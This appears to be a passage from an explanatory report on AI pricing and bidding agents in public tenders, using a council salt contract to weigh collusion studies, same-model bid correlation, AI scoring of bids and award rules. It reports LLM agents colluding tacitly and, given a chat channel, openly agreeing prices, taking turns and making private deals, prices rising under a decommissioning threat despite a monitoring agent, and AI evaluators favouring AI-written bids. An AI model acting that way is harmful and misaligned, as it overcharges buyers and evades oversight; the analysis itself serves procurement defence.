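Mixing vendors didn't reliably lower prices. Markets with two or more models had an average score of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for markets with only one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A market with two Gemini and two Claude agents scored 0.92, higher than markets with only Gemini or only Claude agents. A market with one agent from each vendor scored 0.02, with an average price about 6% above the competitive level. Lee traces much of this to opening prices. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both nearly stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds, so a market containing Gemini tended to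 settle at a high price.

The model that raised prices first earned less than those that followed it. When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, for example, Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, and that small difference gave DeepSeek noticeably more profit. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude did so 18% of the time. As with the Q-learning agents, prices stayed high without much punishment for undercutting.

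Bichler and colleagues studied the market that most resembles a salt contract. Two sellers offered identical goods, and the cheaper one took the whole sale. The researchers used the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, in two kinds of pricing software. In one, the model read the full record of past rounds, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every round. In the other, it read only a summary of its own results, and every 25 or 50 rounds it set the probabilities that ordinary code used to pick prices.

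Buyers kept 15% of the surplus when both sides used the first kind of software and 95% when both used the second. The council would pay 94 a tonne in the first case and 62 in the second. In follow-up tests, in a market with differing products, the information the model received mattered more than how it expressed its price. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history each roughly halved the markup, while asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference.

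A monthly tender is closer to the expensive version, because each contract needs a fresh bid and award notices reveal past winning prices. Hiding prices wouldn't guarantee cheap salt. In a single run pairing the two styles of agent, the price fell from almost the maximum to the equivalent of about 85 a tonne when one agent could no longer see its rival's price. That agent's own sales still showed that high prices were working.

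The experiments' results differ most clearly on how the number of sellers affects prices. Keppo and colleagues' four agents charged 23% above the competitive price, while Lee's four Claude agents charged 43% above it. In Bichler and colleagues' winner-takes-all market, four agents of one type held the maximum price from round 74 onward, while three repeatedly started price wars. Four suppliers can therefore be too few to keep prices down, but those were single runs, so they don't show that adding a fourth supplier raises prices.

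The studies also differ on whether variety among sellers protects buyers. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' goals or the information they could see, while Lee varied only the model, which may explain the different results. Instructions about patience also had mixed effects. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. Keppo and colleagues told their impatient agents to disregard the future entirely, a much stronger instruction that a real supplier has little reason to give.

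### Petrol stations and online sellers

Evidence from real markets is older and concerns simpler software. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't observe which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, they used adoption across each station's brand, which reflects decisions at headquarters more than local conditions.

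In the study's 2020 working-paper version, adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted but rose by 28% if both did. Lee cites this contrast from the version published in 2024, as do Keppo and colleagues.

Better demand forecasting can't easily explain the contrast, since it should also have helped stations with no competitor nearby. The study is therefore good evidence that software can weaken competition when rivals all use it, but it can't show how. The stations might have learned to avoid price wars, followed simple matching rules or bought from the same supplier. The figures are percentages of the margin, not the price. If salt sells at 70 a tonne and costs 60, a 28% higher margin adds 2.80, or 4% of the price.

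Evidence from online sellers shows several ways software can raise prices. In 2016, Chen, Mislove and Wilson examined 1,641 best-selling Amazon products and identified more than 500 sellers whose prices appeared to be automated. Musolff later found that some sellers' programs undercut rivals in small steps, then jumped back to a high price, which rivals' programs followed. Lee describes these patterns as consistent with tacit collusion, and Bichler and colleagues saw similar behavior from language models in simulated markets.

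Brown and MacKay compared five online retailers of allergy medicines, some of which could change prices hourly and others only weekly. If a fast retailer's software automatically undercuts any price, a slow retailer gains little from a price cut and keeps its price high. Brown and MacKay estimated that this raised average prices by about 5%. Each retailer could be pursuing only its own profit, without punishing rivals for price cuts, so high prices among firms that use algorithms don't prove collusion.

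Research that Fish and colleagues cite also provides broader evidence that markups have grown faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But firms choose when to adopt, and software that matches prices more closely to demand could raise markups without weakening competition. None of these studies observed language models bidding against each other or looked at public tenders.

### What changes when one bidder takes the whole contract

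Undercutting is more tempting in a tender than in most of these simulated markets. In Lee's market with four sellers, an agent that cuts its price to 1.50 while its rivals charge the monopoly price raises its profit only from 0.20 to 0.34, because the rivals keep some customers. In a tender with four suppliers, undercutting raises a supplier's share of the profit from a quarter to all of it. Four sellers can therefore sustain collusion only if their discount factor, the weight they give the next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least about 0.55 in Lee's market and 0.75 in the tender. This should make public contracts safer from collusion, but Bichler and colleagues' agents charged close to the maximum even though the cheapest seller took the whole market.

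Those agents could set equal prices and split the sale. A council that wants one supplier can't split the contract, and a run of identical bids would look suspicious, so suppliers might have to take turns. That requires more patience, because the supplier that has just won must wait longest for its next turn. With two suppliers, waiting is worthwhile only if δ / (1 − δ²) ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 0.62 instead of 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 with three suppliers and 0.86 with five. With monthly tenders, δ would still be high enough in all three cases.

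Working out whose turn it is without asking is harder. Award notices help by naming the last winner, but none of the experiments above was designed to test whether agents can learn to rotate contracts. They may find it easier to divide up customers. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two language-model agents sold two products and, without communicating, each gradually withdrew from the one its rival could make more cheaply. Salt suppliers that serve many councils could similarly stop competing for the customers nearest their rivals.

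Unlike the simulated customers, a council can reject all the bids, invite a supplier from further away or combine several months into one larger contract. Its suppliers also have different costs and limited stock, and can't be sure who will bid next time. Each of these makes a high price harder to sustain, though how much they would affect AI agents is unknown.

Agents also learn slowly when tenders are infrequent. In Keppo and colleagues' study, pairs of patient agents needed about 95 rounds to settle on prices, or about eight years of monthly tenders. But Lee's Claude agents usually settled within 10 to 15 rounds, or about a year. If a national purchasing body ordered every day from the same three suppliers, agents like Lee's could settle on a high price in about two weeks.

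## What happens when the parties use the same AI model?

When rival suppliers use the same AI model, their bids can rise and fall together, and the buyer then pays more on average, even without collusion. This effect was small in an experiment with 20 models. The buyer's software is a bigger concern, because AI models that score written proposals often give higher marks to AI-written text.

### Two suppliers, one reading of the tender

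Suppose two salt suppliers have built their bidding agents on the same language model. The council's October tender includes a harsh penalty for late delivery. The model treats such penalties as a serious risk, so both agents add a large margin. In November the penalty is milder, so both bid low. Neither firm knows what software the other uses, and neither agent is keeping its price high to avoid a price war. Unlike tacit collusion, this similar bidding can happen in a single tender.

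To work out the cost, assume that each supplier's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 100. If the bids are independent, the chance that both exceed a price p is ((100 − p) / 40)². Adding up that chance over every price from 60 to 100 gives 40/3, so the expected lowest bid is

60 + 40/3 = 73.3

If the two firms always bid the same price, the lowest bid averages 80. The council pays 6.7 more a tonne, or about 1,330 more for 200 tonnes, because the second bid no longer gives it another chance of a low price. Each firm's bids still average 80 and range from 60 to 100, so checking each firm's prices separately would not reveal the change.

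Adding bidders doesn't lower the expected price if they all bid the same amount. With n independent bidders, the expected lowest bid is 60 + 40/(n + 1), or 66.7 for five. If the five bids are always identical, the council still pays 80 on average, as it would with one bidder.

### How closely real models' bids move together

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured the effect with 20 models from 19 developers. They gave each model three different sets of instructions, creating 60 agents that bid in 200 rounds of a simulated auction. Any sensible bidder would respond to features such as the size and urgency of an order, so the researchers subtracted the part of each bid that those features predicted. They then calculated the correlation between the remainders from different agents, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the remainders rise and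 fall in exact proportion.

The leftover correlation averaged 0.053 between agents using the same model and 0.0001 between agents using different models. The same-model average is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078). The same-model correlation varied by developer, from −0.05 to 0.17.

In the salt example, the correlation was 1. If the two suppliers' bids matched in 5.3% of tenders and were independent in the rest, the correlation would be 0.053 and the council would lose about 0.35 a tonne. This calculation leaves out similarities that the researchers had already subtracted, such as both agents adding the same premium for urgent orders. When they adjusted for only two of the six features, the correlations were 0.110 for agents using the same model and 0.023 for agents using different models.

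The highest bid won in these auctions, whereas a council usually wants the lowest. The same arithmetic applies in reverse, but the experiment doesn't show whether models' bids would be as correlated when they compete to supply something.

The correlation also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The figure of 0.053 comes from a low setting of 0.3. At 0.6 and above, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. A supplier that wants its agent to give the same answer every time would choose a low setting, where the correlation is stronger.

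### Counting independent bidders

A simple count of bidders can be misleading. In the same paper, Xu and colleagues looked at one day of auctions on Ethereum, a public blockchain on which firms bid for the right to assemble the next batch of transactions. The 40 bidding names belonged to 23 operators. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the bidders' squared shares, in this case their shares of leading bids. Grouping the names by operator raised the index from 0.0655 to 0.2277, which is like going from about 15 equally successful bidders to about four.

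Those bidders don't run language models, and a shared operator is a much stronger link than a shared model. A council that receives five salt bids should want to know whether two of the firms have the same owner. If they only use the same model, a correlation of 0.053 suggests they are still almost independent bidders.

Firms that use different models may not be fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and so did more accurate models.

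Xu and colleagues suggest that bidding looks different because a bid has no correct answer for good models to converge on. But a salt bid includes a cost estimate as well as a profit margin. If several models overestimate how many emergency deliveries a cold winter will require, suppliers that use different models could all bid too high.

### When a shared model learns from its users' profits

A shared model could do more harm if its developer keeps training it on the results of its advice. Cao and Hu (2026) analysed this possibility mathematically in *LLM Collusion*. In their analysis, two sellers repeatedly ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and both follow its advice. In one example, each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the more expensive one 1.5. A seller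 therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

In each round, the language model leans toward either high or low prices, and both sellers get advice based on that leaning. Output fidelity is the probability that a piece of advice matches it. Suppose fidelity is 0.85 and the model is equally likely to lean either way. The two sellers then get the same advice 74.5% of the time, and a seller told to charge the high price earns an average of

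0.745 × 3 + 0.255 × 1.5 = 2.62

A seller told to charge the low price earns 0.745 × 2 + 0.255 × 3.5, or 2.38. The high price seems more profitable, so retraining makes the model recommend it more often. But the extra profit came from the rival also charging the high price, usually because the model was leaning toward that price for both sellers.

If fidelity is 0.70, the sellers get the same advice 58% of the time. Sellers then earn 2.37 from the high price and 2.63 from the low price, so retraining pushes prices down. Above a fidelity of 0.789, the turning point in this example, the outcome depends on where the model starts. At 0.85, a model that initially leans toward the high price more than about 15% of the time tends to end up leaning that way about 85% of the time.

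Infrequent retraining makes high prices more likely because a few unlucky rounds have less influence. In simulations that started with an even chance of leaning either way, 15% of runs ended with high prices when retraining happened after every round, and all of them did when it happened every 64 rounds.

The threshold of 0.789 depends on the profits in the example, so it is not a practical safety limit. Suppose two salt suppliers can bid only 80 or 90, draw lots if they tie, and earn nothing if they lose. A model with no initial leaning would need a fidelity of about 0.89 before retraining pushed it toward 90. If the choice were between 70 and 90, any fidelity above 0.5 would be enough, because undercutting would earn less.

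The theory also applies only if the developer learns from both sellers' prices and profits. Cao and Hu note that some consumer services share users' conversations with the developer by default, but salt suppliers' business software might not. In a June 2026 revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, they add that using different providers, introducing random variation or following the advice less often pushes prices back toward the competitive level. In Lee's experiment, however, mixing models clearly reduced collusion only when no two sellers used the same one.

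### When the buyer's software scores AI-written bids

A supplier may use AI to write its bid while the buyer uses AI to assess it. In October 2025, Italy's Council of State ruled on a tender whose winner said it had used ChatGPT-4 to prepare its bid, according to Bird & Bird's *AI in tenders*. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warns that US officials may be using generative AI to assess proposals, often without disclosing this in the tender.

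A model may favour its own writing, but there is stronger evidence that models favour AI-written text in general. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to bid scoring. For each of eight research projects, a human expert and three AI models wrote separate one-page plans. Four scientists and two newer AI models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

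| Reviewer | Human-written plans | AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four scientists | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The gap was largest for clarity and structure, where the AI reviewers gave AI-written plans nearly full marks. Neither reviewer favoured its own company's model, since both gave ChatGPT's plans the highest average score. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only eight human-written plans, and a few weak ones account for much of the gap.

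Product descriptions produced a similar pattern. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between a human-written and an AI-written description of the same item. Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the published data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found that all five models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin also found that, after allowing for how attractive each model's writing was to all the others, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often, which could easily be chance. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

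Some models seem to favour their own writing. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for the same candidates, and nine of them scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators also saw the candidates' CVs, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above the average letter, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) estimated that candidates whose CVs came from the evaluator's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs. The results were mixed when evaluators compared their own versions with another model's.

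AI models also don't always score AI-written text higher. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a model judging documents' relevance to a search didn't score AI-rewritten versions higher. Many real bids will be partly human-written, and the gap may be smaller for those. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored research proposals written by people working with AI only 0.13 points higher than those by people working together.

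### What a preference for AI writing could cost

Suppose the council gives 70 points for price and 30 for a written delivery plan, which an AI model marks out of 5. A supplier's price score is 70 times the lowest bid divided by its own bid. One supplier writes its own plan and bids 70 a tonne. Another submits an equally good plan written by a language model. If the AI-written plan gets 0.9 extra marks, about the gap in the physics study, the second supplier gains 5.4 points and can win with any bid up to about 75.80. The council then pays up to 5.80 a tonne extra for more polished writing. A gap of 0.13 marks would be worth only about 0.80 a tonne.

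Switching to another company's model for scoring probably wouldn't remove most of this advantage, because models tend to rate the same texts highly. If every supplier used AI, the general preference for AI writing would cancel out, but the choice of writing model would still matter. In the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, the two small models that applicants could run free on a laptop did worst. In the most unfair pairing, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places on the shortlist solely because of the choice of writing model. A small salt firm using free software could lose marks in the same way.

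Hard facts reduce the problem. When the evaluators saw only the cover letters, the best-liked model's letters scored 0.45 points above average, but the gap fell to 0.12 when the CVs were included. The evaluators gave the most credit to letters that closely resembled the job advertisement, so a bid that repeats the council's phrases could gain marks without promising anything more. A table of depots, lorries and delivery times gives the evaluator something else to judge.

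The order in which an AI evaluator reads the bids can also affect which one it chooses. In the runs that Żatuchin could check, a median of 40% of choices between two descriptions depended on which came first. Comparing each pair of bids in both orders would show which choices depend on the order.

Telling the evaluator which model wrote a bid could add another bias. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), labels naming rival companies' models raised the scores Claude gave one text by 0.77 points and lowered the scores Gemini gave another by 0.28. If a council requires suppliers to declare their models, it should withhold the declarations from the evaluator.

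### Could a shared model save the council money?

A cheap, widely available model could bring in small firms that can't afford a bid-writing team. J-PAL's *Scaling AI in Public Procurement to Enhance Competition and Performance* describes a planned randomised trial of a similar idea on Chile's national procurement platform. One AI assistant will help public buyers write clearer requests, and another will help suppliers prepare bids. The researchers will measure the number of bidders, the prices and how widely the bids are spread, but there are no results yet.

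In the salt example, a third independent bidder would lower the expected price from 73.3 to 70. If the shared assistant that attracted this bidder also made all three bids coincide in some tenders, the council would still pay less on average than with two bidders, as long as this happened in less than a third of tenders. Xu and colleagues measured a correlation far below that level, so a council has little reason to turn suppliers away for using the same model.

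Better cost estimates could also prevent some bad deals. When suppliers misjudge their costs independently, the lowest bid often comes from the one that underestimated them most. Part of the saving from independent bids may therefore be lost later, when the winner delivers late or asks for more money. IZA's *AI as the evaluator* (2026) reports that AI evaluators are as lenient as people in subjective reviews but perform significantly better when they have objective data. A council would therefore gain more from using one to check delivery distances than to score written proposals.

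Errors are harder to catch when the buyer and seller use the same model. In a study by Kim and colleagues, AI judges scored models less accurate than themselves too highly, especially models from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. If a supplier's agent wrongly assumes that lorries can use a bridge with a weight limit, the council's AI evaluator may make the same assumption and give full marks to a delivery plan that can't work.

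## Which award rules make collusion between bidding agents harder?

No award rule prevents collusion by every kind of bidding agent. Human cartels find it hardest to keep prices up when bids are sealed and the winner is paid what it bid. In simulations, however, simple learning algorithms kept prices high under that rule and competed when the winner was paid the amount of the second-lowest bid. The findings on human cartels are the better guide to most public tenders, because agents there bid too rarely to learn by trial and error but can keep a record of every past award. Having more independent bidders usually makes collusion harder under either rule.

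### What a supplier gains by breaking an agreement

Suppose two salt suppliers, each with costs of 60 a tonne, have agreed that one of them will win January's tender at 90. The other could undercut that bid, and the award rule determines how much it would earn by doing so. In a first-price tender, the winner receives its own bid. In a second-price tender, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. In an open reverse auction, suppliers see each other's bids as they lower their own.

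| Award rule | Chosen winner's bid | Partner's gain from undercutting | What the chosen winner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price tender | 90 | 29.90 a tonne | The result, after losing the contract |
| Second-price tender | 60 | Nothing | The result, after winning the contract |
| Open reverse auction | 90, then as low as 60 | Nothing | Each lower bid as it arrives |

In the first-price tender, the chosen winner must bid 90 to receive 90, so its partner can take the contract by bidding 89.90, and the chosen winner can't respond until February. In the second-price tender, the chosen winner bids 60 while its partner bids 90, and the council still pays 90. To win, the partner would have to bid below 60, and it would then receive only 60. In the open auction, the chosen winner can answer every lower bid until the price reaches 60.

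Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, reached the same conclusion for auctions that sell things. Cartels are stable when bidding is open, but not when bids are sealed and the winner pays its own bid. Graham and Marshall (1987) argued that at second-price and open auctions a ring can gain even if it includes only some of the bidders. Laboratory experiments with people haven't always confirmed this ranking, particularly when cartel members could pay one another.

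The award rule also affects how patient suppliers must be to take turns winning without an agreement. Two suppliers need a discount factor of at least 0.62 under first-price rules, but Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, calculated that they need almost no patience under second-price rules. If they bid the same price every month and let a draw decide the winner, the award rule makes almost no difference. Second-price rules therefore help colluders mainly when they can settle whose turn it is.

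Another weakness of open auctions is that bidders can signal to each other through their bids. Klemperer (2002) describes a German auction of radio spectrum in which each new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann's first bid on one half of the blocks was 18.18 million marks per megahertz. Adding 10% gives almost exactly 20 million, and its rival T-Mobil understood this as an offer to split the market at that price. The auction closed after two rounds, with each company winning half the blocks. Language models could easily interpret such a signal, and making them wait between bids, as Brazil did with bidding robots, would not prevent it.

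Design details can make an open auction less vulnerable to collusion. In *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, Marshall and Marx show that the rules for registering bidders and revealing information during the auction can block some kinds of collusion or unintentionally help them. A council could, for example, show each supplier only its own rank and accept bids only in whole units, which would prevent suppliers from signalling to each other with a bid such as 18.18.

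### Why simple learning agents do the opposite

Banchio and Skrzypacz let two Q-learning agents bid against each other for an item worth 1 to both. The agents could bid any of 19 amounts from 0.05 to 0.95, and their only memory of earlier auctions was a running estimate of each bid's payoff. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. The seller received an average of 0.95, the competitive result, under second-price rules and 0.24 under first-price rules.

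These agents were buying, so their low bids correspond to high prices in a tender. For salt, the equivalent prices are 62 under second-price rules and about 90 under first-price rules.

The difference comes from what happens after one agent tries a new bid. Suppose both agents are bidding 90 under first-price rules and one tries 80. It wins, but soon learns that 88 would also have won and earned more, so it moves back up to just below its rival's 90. The losing agent tries other bids until the two match again, probably not far below 90. If they match at 88, each wins half the time, as before, but earns slightly less. Both still have high estimates of what a bid of 90 earns, so they drift back to it.

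Under second-price rules, the agent that tries a bid of 80 is paid its rival's bid of 90, the same as if it had bid 88, so it has no reason to raise its bid again. Its rival can win again only by bidding below 80, and over many such episodes the bids fall to the competitive level and stay there.

The contrast between the two auction formats largely persisted when Banchio and Skrzypacz changed how the agents experimented or started them at collusive bids. They were testing whether agents in second-price auctions avoided collusion because the game was simpler, because they found more profitable deviations, or because they never discovered collusion. When the researchers added an artificial push toward low bids, agents in second-price auctions also ended up bidding well below the competitive level, which supports the explanation based on how the winner adjusts its bid.

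After each first-price auction, the researchers told each agent the lowest bid that would have won, which also made the agents compete. Google began giving advertisers this information when it switched to first-price auctions in 2019. An agent can use it to work out what every possible bid would have earned, not just the one it made. Once the two salt agents have moved to 88, each can calculate that 90 would now earn nothing, so it lowers its estimate of what 90 would earn and doesn't return to that bid. The simulated agents' bids ended up near 0.90, equivalent to about 64 a tonne.

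These results may not hold for other software. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) attributes the low revenue in first-price auctions to specific implementations of identical Q-learning agents. A million auctions is also realistic for online advertising but not for monthly salt tenders.

### What changes when agents remember

Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that disclosure could make collusion easier if bidding agents remember recent bids. An agent that knows its rival's last bid can punish a price cut, which the memoryless agents in their study could not do deliberately.

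Tai (2026), in *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, simulated agents of this kind in a first-price tender. Two Q-learning suppliers with zero costs chose among seven bids from 0 to 1 and saw both bids from the previous round. After 100,000 rounds, their bids averaged about 0.6, compared with a competitive bid of one-sixth. On the salt scale, those bids are 84 and about 67 a tonne. In one run that Tai examined, an agent that had bid two-thirds responded to a rival's bid of one-half by dropping to one-sixth. Tai describes this response as suggestive of punishment, which the theory of tacit collusion would predict.

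Agents in both studies could learn their rival's last bid. Those in the advertising simulation used it to recalculate what each bid was currently worth, while Tai's agents used it to decide how to react. The studies also used different price steps and discount factors, so memory may not explain the whole contrast.

Language models keep a record of past rounds in their prompts, which makes them more like Tai's agents. In March 2024, Fish and colleagues ran first-price auctions with agents built on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. In 24 runs of 300 auctions each, two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, and each learned what bid would have been enough to win. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments each earned 11.5% of the item's value per auction, while those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%, close to the competitive profit of zero.

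The two agents' combined profit is equivalent to a salt price of about 69 with the first instruction and 60.50 with the second. The disclosure that made the Q-learning agents compete was therefore not enough to make GPT-4 compete. One sentence in the supplier's instructions, which the council can't see, had a larger effect than the disclosure.

A study of electricity markets shows that paying winners something other than their own bid doesn't guarantee competition either. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulates a market where four generators submit offers and each receives the market price at its location, whatever it offered. The agents are reinforcement learners, not language models, and they remember past prices but can't see each other's offers.

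The researchers trained the agents in 18 versions of the market and closely tested three that looked suspicious. In each test, they forced one generator to compete hard. In two of the three versions, its rivals cut their offers, which reduced its profit, and then returned to their earlier behaviour. When the researchers took away the agents' memory and made them short-sighted, this punishment disappeared, but prices did not systematically fall. Limits on the power lines had given some generators market power that didn't depend on collusion. In the third version, market power alone seemed to explain the high prices.

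A salt supplier could be in the same position if its depot were the only one lorries could reach in a snowstorm. Changing the award rule would do little to fix that. For ordinary salt tenders, memory and the small number of rounds both favour sealed, first-price bids. The case for second-price rules is stronger at a central purchasing body where simple algorithms bid for thousands of nearly identical orders, though an official would have to explain why the body pays 75 to a supplier that bid 62.

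### Language models in auctions and in a chat

In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, Tolety tested several language models in repeated Dutch auctions without communication. In the buying version of a Dutch auction, the buyer's offer starts low and rises until a supplier accepts it. Accepting early wins the contract but gives up a higher price, so suppliers gain if they all wait. The models kept prices above the competitive level when there were few bidders, but prices became competitive as the number grew. Some models waited for an obvious moment to accept, and others followed patient strategies that matched the incentives in Tolety's theory. As in a first-price tender, a supplier can break the pattern to win the contract, in this case by accepting one step early, but that temptation didn't make prices competitive when there were few bidders.

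*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) measured how messages between sellers affect prices. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices, and a trade takes place when a buyer's price meets a seller's. Five sellers with costs of 80 faced five buyers who valued the goods at 100, so the competitive price was 90. All the agents in this test ran on GPT-4.1. Over ten sessions in each condition, the average trade price was 90.52 when sellers could message each other and 87.71 when they couldn't.

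Agrawal and colleagues conclude that communication increased collusion. Sellers who could send messages showed more coordination in their written reasoning and asked for higher prices. But the uncertainty ranges for the trade prices overlap, and these sellers earned less in total, about 451 compared with 613 for sellers who could not send messages. They may have lost sales by holding out for high prices.

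Pressure from management had a clearer effect. Some sellers received a message from their chief executive saying they would be decommissioned if they did not maintain healthy margins, and the average price rose to 96.26. Without that pressure, adding a second AI agent that read the sellers' messages and could restrict them brought the price down to 86.24. With both, the price was 96.16, so monitoring made almost no difference under that pressure. GPT-4.1 sellers traded at 91.44 and sellers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 88.63, again with overlapping ranges.

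*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulation with an optional chat, in which agents often agreed on prices outright. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds with sealed bids. They were told to maximise profit and how to send messages, but not what to use the messages for. Sellers proposed minimum prices, took turns at winning and urged one another not to undercut. OpenAI's o3 model then scored each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games scoring 7 or more was 75% for Grok 4, 71% for DeepSeek R1, 51% for o3 itself, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4, 23% for GPT-4o and 19% for Grok 3 Beta.

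All 13 models were 2025 versions, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The percentages also depend on a single model's judgement of whether agents colluded, and they don't measure how far prices rose. Still, the agents needed only a communication channel and a profit goal to collude. When the researchers closed the channel between sellers, some sellers made private deals with individual buyers. A supplier's agent might similarly offer a council's agent a private deal, but the council's duty to treat bidders alike would forbid accepting it.

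Errors by language models can also push prices down. In *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents bid for items whose true value nobody knew. When their valuations were high, they bid so much that they lost money if they won, though feedback on past results reduced the error. A supplier's agent that made the equivalent mistake would underestimate the cost of a hard winter, win the salt contract with a bid that was too low, and then ask for more money.

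### More bidders and larger contracts

In Tai's simulation, adding a third supplier lowered the average bid from about 0.6 to about 0.33, or from 84 to 73 a tonne. Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that collusion was harder for three agents than for two, but the three colluded again when the researchers raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999.

An unpredictable outside bidder also made collusion harder. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added a bidder that bid at random to a first-price auction, the two learning agents mostly bid the equivalent of 74 to 76, compared with an average of about 90 without the outsider. If the agents had coordinated perfectly, their most profitable response to the outsider would have been to bid 80. A council could benefit in the same way from inviting a supplier from another region, even one that wins only occasionally.

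Some algorithms keep colluding as rivals are added. Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, modelled public tenders in which each supplier bids either a fair price or one 30% higher, and the high price pays only if every supplier chooses it. After 100 tenders, pairs of equal suppliers using four of the five algorithms reported both bid high in 3% to 16% of cases. Two suppliers choosing by coin toss would do so 25% of the time. With the fifth algorithm, UCB, the figure was 58%. (UCB picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its payoff, and it was also the exception in the pricing experiments by Bichler and colleagues.)

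When five UCB suppliers of equal size and cost competed, all five bid high 43% of the time, compared with 3% if each had chosen by coin toss. When the five differed in size and costs, they all bid high only 8% of the time. Differences between suppliers therefore mattered more here than having five suppliers instead of two. The simulation allowed only two prices, which makes it far easier for agents to bid the same price than in a real tender.

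A council can also make undercutting more tempting by offering a larger contract. Suppose that suppliers normally share the profit from monthly tenders, and the council then offers a one-off contract worth k months of profit. A supplier that undercuts wins all of it instead of an average of 1/n, but loses its share of the profits from later months. Undercutting pays if

k > δ / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ))

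If suppliers value profit a year from now at 80% of profit today, the one-off contract must cover more than about 13 months' supply of salt to break up collusion among five suppliers, and more than four years' supply if there are only two. Combining a few months' orders would therefore do little by itself, although it would also give suppliers fewer chances to learn from each other. A contract large enough to break up collusion could be too large for small firms to supply, and losing those firms would undo some of the benefit.

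### Price limits

A reserve price is a limit above which the council rejects every bid. Assume each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100 a tonne and the council values salt at 100. In an open auction with two competing suppliers, the price stops at the higher of their two costs, and the council saves an average of 13.30 a tonne compared with paying 100. A limit of 80 would raise the average saving to 16.70, but in one tender out of four neither supplier could meet it. Adding a third supplier instead of a limit would raise the average saving to 20 and avoid that risk.

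A price limit does less against learning agents. When Banchio and Skrzypacz imposed one equivalent to 92 a tonne, first-price bids above it disappeared, but the agents still colluded on the prices that remained. The limit seemed to help them settle on the most profitable price still available. The agents could learn the limit by trial and error, so keeping a fixed limit secret would not have protected the buyer for long.

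Keeping the price limit secret is more useful if the council changes it between tenders, for example in line with fuel costs, so that bidders learn little about February's limit from a bid rejected in January. Officials could record the limit before they open the bids and publish it later, so that an auditor can check that nobody adjusted it to favour a supplier. The council must also be prepared to reject every bid, and suppliers won't believe that it is if the depot is empty.

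A price floor, below which the council rejects bids, is a poor way to prevent collusion. It makes collusion slightly harder to sustain because it weakens the threat of a price war. With a floor of 70, two suppliers in a price war still earn 10 a tonne between them instead of nothing, so holding the price at 90 requires a discount factor of at least 0.6 rather than 0.5. With five suppliers, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.86. But the floor also raises the competitive price from 60 to 70, so the council pays 10 more a tonne whenever its suppliers compete. A rule that excludes abnormally low bids can have the same effects if suppliers can predict the cutoff.

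### What to publish, and when

Publishing results exposes officials to scrutiny but also helps suppliers' agents notice a price cut. Sadoune and colleagues add that published tender data can train bidding software, although the same data has helped researchers and regulators detect cartels.

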